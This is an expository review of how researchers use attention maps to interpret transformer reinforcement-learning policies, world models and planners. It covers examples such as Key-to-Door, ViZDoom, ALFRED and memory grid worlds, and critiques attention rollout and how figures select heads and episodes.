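# Interpretability of attention in transformer-based reinforcement learning policies

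## Transformer policies, context windows and attention maps

A transformer policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's next action from a stretch of the agent's recent history, including its observations, its actions and, in some designs, how much reward it still has to collect. The network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each item in the history contributes to the processing of another item. Researchers plot these weights as images called attention maps and use them as evidence for claims about what an agent remembers and why a longer history improves or worsens its performance. How well a map supports such claims depends on the task, how the policy learned, and how the researcher reduced thousands of weights to one image.

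### Reinforcement learning and the need for history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. At each timestep the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent sees into an action. The agent aims for a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that can see the present state needs no history to act optimally.

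Under partial observability, an agent often can't choose the right action from its current observation alone, because that observation lacks information it needs. In the textbook example, a T-shaped maze, a sign at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, but the sign is out of sight by the time the agent gets there. A good policy therefore has to take past observations as input or carry a summary of them forward.

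*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) distinguishes a policy's context length, the number of recent timesteps it receives, from its memory length, the smallest n such that its choice of action depends only on the last n timesteps. A policy can receive 100 timesteps and use only the most recent one. The relevant quantity for a task is the shortest memory length that still allows a policy to act optimally. Ni and colleagues prove that this is at most the number of timesteps needed to predict the next observation and the expected reward.

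Their hand-made estimates of how many steps an agent must remember vary widely across existing benchmarks. Their own maze, the Passive T-Maze, requires memory of the whole episode, up to 1,500 steps. A grid-world memory task with episodes of up to 1,445 steps requires at most 51. In Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the first thing it saw for as many as 831 steps, but the estimate is only 2 steps, presumably because the agent can copy its own previous answer. A good policy there could put all its attention on the latest action and none on the first observation, which the task is nominally about.

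### Where transformer policies come from

Some transformer policies are trained by reinforcement learning proper. The network in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a history of observations and estimates the value of each possible action, which is the expected return after taking it. The network is trained on its value estimates for every timestep in the history, not just the latest.

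Other transformer policies learn from recorded trajectories. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model of the same name that trains without interacting with the environment. It learns to predict the next action in a fixed dataset of trajectories produced by other policies. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) added a second stage in which the network continues learning from its own episodes.

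A third use of transformers is as a world model, which predicts what the environment will do, paired with a planner that searches those predictions for good actions. The Trajectory Transformer, a contemporary of the Decision Transformer, is close to this design because it predicts states and returns as well as actions. Attention maps from world models need separate handling because predicting the next observation may require a lot of information that is irrelevant to choosing an action. A world model's attention to a past event is therefore weak evidence that the event matters for action.

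### From a trajectory to tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of vectors called tokens, so a trajectory has to be divided into tokens first. The Decision Transformer represents each timestep with a return-to-go token, a state token and an action token, in that order. The return-to-go is the total reward still to be collected. In training, it comes from the recorded trajectory. When the policy runs, the user sets it as a target, and the program subtracts the reward received after each step. If the target is 10 and the first reward is 1, the next return-to-go token is 9.

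The context window holds the last K timesteps, with three tokens each, so K = 30, the setting Chen and colleagues used for most Atari games, means 90 tokens. The last of these is the action the policy has yet to choose, which the network predicts at the position of the current state token. A map over tokens has three columns for every timestep, and their sum is the weight on that timestep. A map of only these totals would look the same for a policy that puts heavy weight on old returns-to-go and ignores old states as for one that does the reverse.

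The choice of tokens also determines how much detail an attention map can show. On Atari, a convolutional network first compresses each visual input into a single state token, so the model's attention maps can pick out a moment but can't show which part of the screen mattered at that moment.

### The attention computation

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that nearly all of these models use:

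softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These vectors are the rows of Q, K and V. (The matrix K is unrelated to the context length K.) To update token i, the layer computes a score for every token j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

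A policy must not see the future during training, so a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly 0.

If the third token of a sequence has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for the first, second and third tokens, exponentiating them gives 7.39, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 after rounding. These weights form one row of an attention map. If there is a fourth token, the mask sets its weight to 0.

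A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token in the window is useful to it. Three tokens with scores of 0, for example, each get a weight of one third. The weights also depend on window length: a token with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.79 alongside two tokens with scores of 0, but only 0.08 alongside 89 of them, although it still outweighs each one by a factor of 7.4. Attention therefore looks more spread out in a map from a long window than in one from a short window, even if the scores have not changed.

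### Heads, layers and positions

An attention head is one attention computation with its own learned matrices, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, and described the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one more matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to each head independently adding its own output to a running total, which the paper calls the residual stream. Each token has its own residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Between attention layers, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

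On this account, a head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and the attention weights determine only which tokens the information comes from. What the head reads from those tokens and writes to the destination depends on the value and output matrices, which attention maps don't show. A token can therefore receive a large weight but have little effect on the head's output, and tokens that regularly do so are known as attention sinks.

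Stacking layers also makes attention weights harder to interpret. In the first layer, the vector at position 5 represents only the fifth token. In later layers, it also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a weight on position 5 in layer 4 may reflect something that happened at position 2.

Attention by itself also ignores the order of tokens, so designers add a positional encoding, a vector that marks each token's place. The Decision Transformer learns one vector per timestep, which the timestep's three tokens share. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on some simulated walking tasks worked better without this vector. They point out that when rewards are never negative, the return-to-go never rises during an episode, so it already roughly indicates the timestep. They kept the encoding in their sparse-reward mazes, where the return-to-go doesn't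 indicate the timestep.

### Making a map

Zheng and colleagues' network has four layers of four heads, and a window of 20 timesteps contains 60 tokens. For a single decision, each head has 1,830 weights that can be nonzero after masking, which makes 29,280 across the 16 heads. Every published attention map is a selection or summary of a large set of weights like this one.

The simplest option is to plot the attention weights of one head. The plot shows that head's weights exactly but omits the other 15 heads. If the researcher chose the head because its pattern looked sensible, the reader can't tell how typical it is.

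Averaging attention over heads avoids having to choose one, but it can hide differences between them. If one head puts all its weight on the first timestep and another puts all its weight on the latest, their average is the same as for two heads that each split their weight evenly between those timesteps. The average also counts all heads equally, even though their outputs can differ greatly in size.

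Averaging attention weights over many episodes gives a steadier picture than a single run. It works well for patterns tied to a fixed distance, such as attention to the previous two steps, but obscures patterns tied to events. If an agent always attends to the moment it picked up a key, and that moment falls at step 5 in one episode and step 12 in the next, the average shows weak attention spread across the early steps. Chen and colleagues instead superimposed the weights from all timesteps of one successful episode, which keeps the events visible but doesn't show whether other episodes have similar patterns.

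None of this deals with the mixing across layers. Attention rollout is an attempt to do so. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. The residual stream also carries every token's own content forward unchanged, so they replace each layer's head-averaged matrix W by

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

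where I is the identity matrix, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers. The product estimates how much of each *input* token ends up at each position at the top.

The evidence for attention rollout comes from a small language model that predicted whether a verb is singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out input words one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these measurements was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared against gradients instead, the top-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, both close to zero.

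That verb model had no causal mask, but policies usually have one. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a mask would bias rollout towards the earliest tokens, and an example with two tokens shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the second token always splits its attention evenly between the two. After the correction for the residual connection, its row is 0.25 and 0.75. Over four such layers, rollout gives the second token a weight of 0.75⁴, or 0.32, on itself and 0.68 on the first. Over six layers, the weight on the first rises to 0.82. The heads showed no preference, yet the map suggests that the policy attends mostly to the start of its window. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a masked model that reads images and text, and reports large artefacts at the last two image patches, which it tentatively attributes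 to the mask, so the distortion may not always favour the earliest tokens.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, describe the method's limits in general terms. They note that it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. They also apply a classical result about products of matrices whose rows sum to 1. When the Dobrushin coefficient (half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows) is small, all rows of the rollout matrix are nearly the same, so the map barely depends on which token is being explained. The coefficient shrank with depth in the networks they trained to predict age from blood chemistry, and they stress that this uniformity is no sign of learning. The problem looks worse under a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row stays at 1 followed by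 zeros, and if the other rows converge on a common profile, they must also put all their weight on the first token.

Rollout also does not use the model's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, the map is the same whichever class scores highest. For a policy, the same map would have to explain both why the agent turned left and why it didn't turn right.

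### Attention over time and attention over an image

"Attention" in reinforcement learning often refers to regions of an image. In *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019) put a self-attention module inside the convolutional network of an Atari agent. The network's input was a stack of four greyscale frames, so it could use only those four frames of history. The published maps were computed from the gradient of the chosen action's score and overlaid on the latest frame; they don't plot attention weights. Such a map can show that an agent responds to an enemy in the corner. In a map of attention over past timesteps, by contrast, the columns are timesteps, and the question is how far back the policy's memory reaches.

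### Two experiments on context length, and three questions

Claims about long context windows usually rest on one of two experiments that are easy to confuse. A retraining comparison trains a separate policy for each context length and compares their returns. Chen and colleagues did this on Atari with context lengths of 30 or 50 timesteps against a length of 1, and the single-step policies scored lower. Test-time truncation shortens the history given to a policy that has already been trained. Zheng and colleagues trained policies with 20 timesteps and then ran them with 1, 5 or 20, and the best setting varied by task.

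Truncating a trained policy's context and training a new policy on short windows can give different results. A policy may have learned to use old observations in a task that doesn't require them. It will then do badly when truncated, while a new policy trained on short windows does fine. A long window may also help mainly during training, in which case the trained policy can tolerate truncation but a policy trained on short windows does worse. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar effect in their recordings, which mix the behaviour of many policies. Context may help the network identify which policy it is imitating, and so learn better. Truncation may also give the network a short history unlike anything it met in training. This is less of a concern for Decision Transformers, because the training loss covers every position in the window, including the first, which sees a single timestep.

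Researchers have used attention maps to study where a policy's attention weight goes, which parts of the history its actions depend on, and why a longer context window helps or hurts. A map shows the weights directly, but only for the heads and episodes included in it. Dependence is a claim about what would happen if the history were different, so testing it requires altering the history or the network, or at least measuring gradients. Explaining the effect of window length requires comparing different policies, or two ways of running the same policy, and a map of one policy in one window covers only one side of that comparison.

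## Attention maps of models trained on recorded trajectories

The 2021 papers on the Trajectory Transformer and the Decision Transformer both included attention maps. Because the Trajectory Transformer also predicts states and rewards, its maps may reflect requirements that don't apply to a model trained only to predict actions.

### Recent transitions and repeated actions

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) gave each number in a trajectory its own token. A robot with 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action takes 15 tokens per timestep, counting the reward. An attention map can therefore distinguish one joint angle from another. The model, called the Trajectory Transformer, sorts each number into one of a fixed set of bins and predicts the bins one after another, much as a language model predicts words. It chooses actions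 by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps those with the highest predicted reward.

The published maps come from hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They show two of the network's 16 heads, one in the first layer and one in the third, and omit the reward tokens. In one head, most of the attention weight for predicting both states and actions falls on the previous transition. Janner and colleagues call this a discovered Markovian strategy, because it matches the assumption behind the Markov decision process.

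The other head's map is striped because each state dimension attends to its own values at several earlier timesteps. A prediction of the knee angle, for example, would draw mainly on past knee angles. When predicting actions, this head puts more weight on past actions than on past states. This surprised the researchers, because behaviour cloning, the standard way to imitate recorded behaviour, computes an action from states alone. They compared the pattern to the smoothing that some planning algorithms use to prevent abrupt changes between successive actions.

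The recordings alone may explain the stripes. A hopping robot's motor commands change gradually and repeat with each hop, so recent actions predict the next one well, even if the policy that made the recordings computed every action from the state. The striped head may have picked up this regularity even if it is not a good rule for control, and the attention map doesn't show whether it is.

There is better evidence for the Markovian head. Janner and colleagues built a variant of the same architecture with a window that covered at most one past timestep. They tested it on humanoid, a simulated robot with a much more complex body. They sampled 1,000 trajectories from a fixed starting point to estimate the probability each model assigned to each state at each future timestep, then measured the likelihood of the states the real policy had visited in held-out recordings. The Markovian variant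 did about as well as the full model. When they hid each state dimension with 50% probability, the longer history mattered more.

The small loss of accuracy supports the Markovian reading of the map, because a model restricted to the previous transition should lose little if that transition contains everything needed to predict the next state. A large loss would have suggested that other heads were bringing in older information that the plotted head left out. The test with hidden values is different because an earlier timestep can then supply a number that the latest one lacks. The full model could also predict 100 steps of humanoid movement realistically, while an older type of model failed after a few dozen. Janner and colleagues concluded that the Markovian variant's success suggested much of this advantage came from the architecture and from predicting one number at a time, not from the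 long history.

The control used a different robot from the one in the plots, and it measured prediction accuracy, not the reward an agent collected. It shows that one past timestep is enough for good predictions on this kind of task, but the full model may still use more. The striped head appears to do so, since it reads several timesteps back. The variant could also still attend to the previous action, so we can't tell from its success whether predicted actions depend more on past actions or on past states. Janner's dissertation, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), describes the two patterns in the same terms. The patterns remain an early result from two heads on one benchmark.

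### Attention to single events

Chen and colleagues studied attention over longer gaps with a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Conventional reinforcement learning does poorly on this task because the reward comes long after the action that made it possible. The Decision Transformer learned from recordings of random movement, with the entire episode in its context window. It succeeded in 71.8% of attempts after training on 1,000 episodes and in 94.6% after 10,000. Conservative Q-learning, which passes value estimates back one timestep at a time, succeeded in about 13% with either amount of data.

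The attention map comes from a separate experiment rather than from this policy. The experiment tested whether a transformer can act as a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Chen and colleagues modified the model to predict actions and returns, including the first return-to-go, which the user normally supplies. In the successful episode they plotted, attention concentrates on steps near the key pickup and the arrival at the door. They don't identify the layer or head in the caption or the accompanying discussion. They concluded that the model had learned to associate states with rewards, which let it predict value accurately.

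This is a reasonable conclusion about a critic. The door brings a reward only if the agent has the key, so a good estimate in the last room must account for what happened in the first. The best action in the last room doesn't depend on the key, though. An agent with the key should walk to the door, and one without it can't earn anything, so it loses nothing by doing the same. As long as the agent can see which room it is in, it can solve the task without remembering the key. An imitator trained only on the successful recordings reached 95.1%, about the same as the Decision Transformer. The map is therefore weak evidence that the policy uses its memory of the key.

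Chen and colleagues also tracked the critic's predicted probability of reward through episodes with three different outcomes, and found that it changed as events unfolded. So the critic's output responds to events of the kind that stand out in the map, although the information could reach the output by a route other than the plotted weights. The map also superimposes the weights from all timesteps, which gives early events more chances to stand out. Under a causal mask, every later token can attend to the key pickup, but only the last few can attend to the arrival at the door. The paper's comparison of long and single-step windows used Atari games, so it doesn't test this map either.

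A later study, *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024), found attention to single events in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. A player can turn, walk and shoot at the same time, and a standard Decision Transformer compresses such a combination into one action token. The study's model has a token for each component, so an attention map can separate shooting from turning. In the Deadly Corridor task, which has four action components, a window of 60 timesteps contains 360 tokens. The network has 64 heads in eight layers.

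Moodley and colleagues plotted attention over one 47-step run of My Way Home, in which the agent must navigate a maze of rooms. Several heads in layer 6 focused on action tokens. As the agent rounded a corner, later tokens attended back to the two action tokens of step 12, at the start of the turn. Moodley and colleagues report that this behaviour recurred through the episode with other action patterns. Heads in layer 2 focused on a few states instead. In one of these heads, the focus moved from step 3 to step 21 and then to step 41, which they suggest may reflect a handover from one state to the next on the way to the goal.

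In Deadly Corridor, where the agent has to get past attacking enemies, it fired at an enemy at step 21. Later states attended to that step, as did the attack tokens of steps 31 and 32, shortly before an enemy came back into range and the agent fired again. Moodley and colleagues found this pattern in at least two heads, one in layer 1 and another in layer 3 according to the paper's text, or layer 2 according to the caption. They take this as a sign that the earlier firing state directly influenced the later attack actions.

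The order of the tokens is a problem for that interpretation. Like the original Decision Transformer, the model predicts the whole action at the position of the state token. The attack token for step 31 enters the sequence only after the agent has chosen that step's action, so its attention to step 21 can affect only later choices. To explain the action at step 31, a map needs to show attention from that step's state token, or from earlier tokens that feed into it.

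The action tokens also contain image information, because Moodley and colleagues combine each component with an embedding of what the agent saw at that timestep before turning it into a token. A head that attends to a turning action could be using the turn, the view of the corner, or both. Models trained without the added image information had an average reward of 0.747 out of 1 in My Way Home, compared with 0.964 with it, and 12.28 in Deadly Corridor, compared with 14.88. The results without it varied widely between runs, and the difference in My Way Home disappeared when the window was twice as long. The image information therefore seems useful at least some of the time, but comparing token designs doesn't show what any particular head uses.

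Both studies identify important events after the fact, by looking up what happened at the steps with the most attention weight. In Deadly Corridor the agent meets enemies repeatedly, so even a step chosen at random has a fair chance of falling near a fight. Comparing how often highly attended steps coincide with fights to the rate for all steps, over many episodes, would be more convincing.

### Attention within a single moment

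Some attention maps of Decision Transformers show attention between parts of one observation. Adair and Johnson (2024), in *A Decision Transformer Approach to Grain Boundary Network Optimization*, adapted code from the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network that plays many video games. As they describe it, that network divides each screen into sections, each with its own token, and uses a block causal mask that lets all the sections of a screen attend to one another while still hiding the future. They also report that its developers, like Chen and colleagues, presented the attention matrix as a way to see where the model is "looking". In such a model, a large weight can fall on an earlier moment or on another part of the same screen. A researcher comparing its memory with that of a model that uses one token per screen would first have to add up the weights on each screen's sections.

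Adair and Johnson's own model designs materials. Nickel consists of small crystals called grains, and hydrogen spreads along the boundaries between them at a rate that depends partly on the grains' orientations. Adair and Johnson had turned the search for good orientations into a puzzle video game. They trained a Decision Transformer on nearly 900 recorded games played by people to select a grain and an operation, such as a rotation. The model's context window covers four decisions, and each grain has its own state and action tokens.

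Adair and Johnson's map shows attention between grains at step 51 of one run, when the model rotated grain 4 and the material improved considerably. In the row for grain 4, grains 2 and 9 have the highest scores, although grain 2 is not a neighbour. The overall rate of diffusion depends on how boundaries connect across the material, so they suggest that the model may have learned something about these longer-range relationships.

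One row is weak evidence for this. If a grain touches only some of the others, a head with no preference for distant grains would still often rank one of them in its top two. It would help to know how often non-neighbours rank highest over many decisions. The model also adds information about the whole boundary network to every grain's token, so a neighbour's token can already reflect conditions further away. Adair and Johnson caution that researchers still debate how to interpret attention scores. They describe the plotted scores as products of queries and keys, which rank the grains but aren't shares of a total. All the rows and columns belong to the same moment, so the map can't show whether the model uses its history.

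### World models and planners

Robine, Höftmann and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions*, trained a world model for each of 26 Atari games on roughly two hours of play. The transformer predicts the next state and reward from past states, actions and rewards. A separate policy network learns to act in imaginary sequences of play that the transformer generates.

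Robine and colleagues' main map shows attention in each layer for one imagined sequence from Assault, a shooting game. Much of the weight goes to the current action and the last three states. Some also goes to older states and rewards, with two large positive rewards standing out, and little goes to past actions. The researchers say the weight on those two rewards confirms that the model uses the rewards in its input, and they suggest that the rewards mark events useful for prediction.

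They also tested the value of this input directly by removing rewards and comparing scores on three games. The rewards improved scores considerably in some games and made little difference in others, probably because states and actions were enough for correct predictions there. This supports the claim that a world model can benefit from past rewards, but it doesn't show that the two rewards in the Assault sequence changed any prediction. Because the sequence is imaginary, those rewards may be the model's own earlier predictions rather than points scored in a real game.

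The agent does not use this attention when it plays. Its policy receives only the current state, which encodes the last four frames, and Robine and colleagues leave out the transformer at this stage to save computation. The policy therefore has almost no memory, although the world model that helped train it can attend to rewards from long ago.

The lack of attention to past actions also contrasts with the striped head in the Trajectory Transformer. The difference in training targets may explain this contrast. Old actions add little to a prediction of the next state because the states that followed them are already in the window and reflect their effects. Past actions are useful to a model that also has to predict the next recorded action, because behaviour is often repetitive.

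Diffusion planners differ even more from policies. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and removes it over many steps until a plausible sequence of future states remains. Janner's planner, Diffuser, generates all the timesteps of a plan at the same time, so a state early in the plan can depend on a later one, such as the goal. Each denoising step makes only nearby parts of the plan consistent with each other, and the whole plan becomes coherent over many steps. A transformer can connect distant parts of the plan in a single step.

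Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models on maze navigation, a walking ant robot and a robot arm in a kitchen. Most earlier planners for such tasks used a U-Net, a convolutional network, but a transformer of comparable size did better on 8 of 9 datasets. Lu, Han and colleagues also plotted the attention weights in the transformer's first layer during denoising.

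The sequence in their recommended planner contains the current state and a series of future states, but no earlier observations. Attention between distant positions therefore connects two parts of an imagined future. In a maze, for example, it could help make an early turn consistent with the end of the route. A planner may need to attend across 30 steps even in a fully observable maze where the agent needs no memory, whereas a policy that attends to something 30 steps ago may be using information that is no longer visible. Long-range attention in a planner is not evidence that a policy benefits from a longer history.

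The two kinds of map also show distance on different scales. Lu and colleagues found that plans usually worked better when they skipped timesteps. If a plan includes only every tenth timestep, neighbouring columns in its attention map are 10 timesteps apart.

The planner also has more steps between attention and action. The transformer generates many candidate plans, and a critic picks the best one. Another network then infers the action from the current state and the next state in that plan. Attention to the far end of the plan can influence the action only by changing that next state or which plan the critic picks. The comparison with the U-Net shows that the transformer works well in this system, but the two networks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that long-range attention caused the improvement.

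### Common patterns and independent checks

In maps that show attention over past timesteps, the Trajectory Transformer and the Atari world model both put heavy weight on the most recent transitions. Both models predict states in environments where the recent past largely determines what comes next. The Key-to-Door, ViZDoom and Atari maps also have peaks at particular earlier events, such as a key pickup, a shot or a reward. Past actions receive attention in one head of the Trajectory Transformer and several heads of the ViZDoom model, but hardly any in the world model.

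Most of these observations rest on single examples. The Key-to-Door map comes from one episode and the grain-boundary map from one decision, while the ViZDoom plots show one run per task. Robine and colleagues discuss one imagined sequence in detail and put further maps in an appendix. Janner and colleagues call their two patterns the primary ones, but they don't say how many of the other 14 heads have similar patterns.

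The Markovian pattern has the strongest independent support, from the variant with a short window. The experiment without rewards gives some support to the interpretation of the world-model map, and the changing reward predictions give some to the interpretation of Key-to-Door. The specific claims about turning actions and distant grains have no independent support. None of these checks changed the plotted model's attention or history in the plotted episode to see whether it would have acted differently.

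## Attention maps of agents in tasks that require memory

In a task built to require memory, the designer chooses which past observation the agent will need. A researcher can therefore predict, before seeing the attention map, which column should stand out. Such tasks also often have a simple baseline. If the cue indicates which of two goals is correct, an agent that forgets it will still be right about half the time, so a single success is weak evidence of memory, while a success rate well above 50% is strong evidence.

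The comparison works best when the cue appears only once and nothing else in the input reveals the same information. Even then, the designer knows only where that information entered the context window. The trained network may carry it to the output by any of several routes.

### Beacons and flags

The most direct comparison comes from an early paper, *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its agents learned by trial and error in Gym-Gridverse, a set of small grid worlds. In the memory task, coloured beacons stand at one end of a hallway and two flags at the other, and the agent must reach the flag that matches the beacons. The colours change at random between episodes. The agent sees only a block of six cells in front of it, so it loses sight of the beacons when it turns around. The input is a window of 50 observations, with no actions or rewards.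 Each observation is one token, so every column of the attention map is one timestep.

One map shows an episode on a 7×7 grid with a green beacon. Every observation after the beacon attends strongly to it, including the one in which the green flag comes into view. In another 7×7 episode, the agent comes across a yellow flag before seeing any beacon. It moves on, finds a red beacon and later reaches the red flag. Every observation after the red beacon again attends strongly to the frame containing it.

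In one episode on a 5×5 grid, the agent sees both flags in its first observation and then finds a blue beacon. Near the end of the episode, it can see only the green flag. The attention map for that step shows the agent attending to the beacon frame and to the first frame, which contains the flags' relative positions. At the same step, it moves backwards towards the blue flag.

The researchers conclude that the agent has learned which observations are important. The 5×5 map is the best evidence for this, because the two frames together contain the information missing from the current view. The attention to the beacon from every later frame is less specific evidence. An agent halfway down the hallway doesn't need the colour yet, so the head may give unusual observations a high score at all times. Agents trained without positional encodings succeeded in 85.5% of 7×7 episodes, compared with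 75.2% for the standard agent, though this difference is close to the noise between runs. The agents without encodings evidently didn't need to know when they had seen the beacon, which suggests attention can find it by its content alone.

Both 7×7 maps omit weights below 0.2 for readability. The weights in a row add up to 1, so at most five can reach 0.2, and the map looks sparse however the head distributes the rest. For example, if a late observation gives the beacon 0.25 and spreads the other 0.75 evenly over 25 frames, each of those frames gets 0.03 and is omitted. The map then shows a single bar at the beacon, although three quarters of the weight went elsewhere.

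The cut also affects early and late rows differently. A head that attends evenly to all frames gives each one 0.33 in the third row, so all three bars appear. In the fortieth row it gives each frame 0.025, so the row is blank. A weight of 0.2 in that row is eight times an even share, so the late bars at the beacon do reflect uneven attention. But the reader can't tell whether a flag frame got 0.19 or nothing. The caption of the 5×5 map doesn't mention a cut.

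The network has two layers of eight heads, and the paper doesn't specify which of the 16 it plots, or whether it plots an average. An average of 0.2 over eight heads would be a much stronger result than 0.2 in the one head that looked best. Maps from failed episodes would also help, and there must have been many such episodes, since the standard agent failed about a quarter of the time on the 7×7 grid. If the agent ignored the beacon in those episodes, that would support the evidence from the maps. If it attended to the beacon and still failed, something must have gone wrong elsewhere in the network or in its navigation.

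### What a match between map and cue establishes

A first-layer head that puts a large weight on the beacon frame can use whatever that frame's value vector contains, but the map doesn't show whether that includes the colour. The green and red episodes produce the same pattern, a strong column at the beacon, because the weight only identifies the frame. An agent whose value matrix discarded colour could produce this map in every episode and still choose the wrong flag half the time.

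The actual agent does better than this, with a success rate of 75.2%. In the same paper, an agent without memory never got above 50% on any task. The beacon is the only source of the colour, so the 75.2% success rate means that the colour affects the agent's actions in many episodes. The map is also meant to show that the colour reaches the action through the plotted weights, which the success rate doesn't test.

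The beacon's colour can also reach the last step indirectly. A second-layer head can read it from a later frame that picked it up in the first layer, so the agent can choose the right flag without attending directly to the beacon at the last step. A missing column in the attention map is therefore poor evidence that the agent has forgotten the colour. To find out whether a particular action depends on the beacon, a researcher could change only its colour in the recorded history and check whether the agent now prefers the other flag. Cutting the connection to the beacon in the plotted head would test whether the action depends on that direct route. A later section covers this kind of intervention.

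### Household tasks

In *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021) trained an agent to imitate demonstrations of household chores in a simulator. The tasks come from ALFRED, a benchmark with written instructions, and take 50 timesteps on average. The model receives the instructions, every camera frame so far and the latest action. They computed its attention maps using attention rollout over two layers.

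In one episode, the agent walks past a microwave at step 8 and picks up an apple at step 18. At step 19, when it has to heat the apple, it attends to the frame from step 8. In another episode, it washes a cloth at step 20 and, at step 31, attends to the frame that shows the open tap. Other maps show the agent attending to the moment it sliced a potato when it needs a slice 21 steps later, and to the moment it moved one pan while it picks up an identical one.

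The cloth is the closest of these to a designed memory cue, because a clean cloth looks much like a dirty one, so the current view gives little evidence of whether the agent has washed it. The microwave is a weaker example because the written instructions tell the agent to walk to the left of the fridge to face the microwave, so the agent could find it without remembering the earlier frame.

The maps leave out the current frame because its score is always much higher than the others. Rollout partly causes this high score, because its correction for the residual connection leaves the current frame with at least 0.5² = 0.25 after two layers, regardless of the attention weights. The colours are also normalised, so a bright red frame has a high score relative to other past frames but may have a small share of the total. Rollout's bias towards the earliest tokens under a causal mask is less of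 a concern here, since the reported peaks fall well after the first frame.

Pashevich and colleagues also trained agents that could see less of the visual history. On validation tasks in familiar rooms, agents with access to all frames succeeded 33.8% of the time, those with the last 16 frames 33.5%, and those with only the latest frame 28.9%. Most of this success therefore doesn't require attention to past frames. A 16-frame window is long enough to include the earlier frames in the microwave, cloth and pan examples, but not the slicing of the potato. The small difference between 16 frames and the full history suggests that attention to frames outside this window rarely determines whether the agent succeeds, although it could have mattered in the potato episode.

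All the visual maps show successful episodes, but even the best version of the agent failed more than half of these tasks. A separate set of maps, which show attention to the words of the instructions, includes failures. These maps compare an agent whose language encoder had extra training with one whose encoder had not. When the task involved a bat, the first agent attended strongly to the word "bat" and found the bat, while the second spread its attention over several words and failed. In a task that needed a knife, the first agent again attended strongly to the object's name and succeeded, while the second spread its attention and picked up a fork.

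In a third task, the agent had to cool an egg in a refrigerator and then heat it in a microwave. The agent without the extra training gave similar attention to the words for both appliances and wrongly heated the egg first. The agent with the extra training attended more to the word for the refrigerator and cooled the egg first. Attention and behaviour agree in all three comparisons, but the extra training could have changed far more than the attention weights. Diffuse attention may be a symptom of misunderstanding the instructions rather than the cause of the failure.

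### Control tasks without a single cue

In many control problems, the information the agent lacks is spread over its history. Engineers often use a PID controller for such problems, which computes an action from the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (Char and Schneider, 2023) bases its policies on the same principle. Each head in the network takes a weighted sum of past timesteps. Some heads use fixed weights, such as equal weights for a plain sum or weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past (exponential smoothing). Others learn their weights through attention.

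The published maps come from a variant with only attention heads. They show all six heads for each of 20 combinations of task and training setting, averaged over a few runs. Showing all 120 heads avoids selection bias. Averaging also obscures less here than in a task with a key or a beacon, because no single event shifts from run to run.

One set of memory tasks uses simulated robots and hides either their positions or their velocities from the agent. The attention maps from these tasks have no cue to look for, but a researcher can compare them with a known formula. In the task that hides the velocities of the half-cheetah, a running robot, Char and Schneider describe the attention pattern as a poor reproduction of exponential smoothing. They found the same in every attention head across the robot tasks.

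The heads behaved differently in a simpler task, where the agent pushes a mass on a spring towards a target. The mass, spring stiffness and damping vary between episodes. The heads attended to timesteps near the start, when most of the movement happens, and the researchers think this could be useful. This is plausible because the early movement depends on how heavy the mass is and how stiff the spring is, so the agent could infer both from it.

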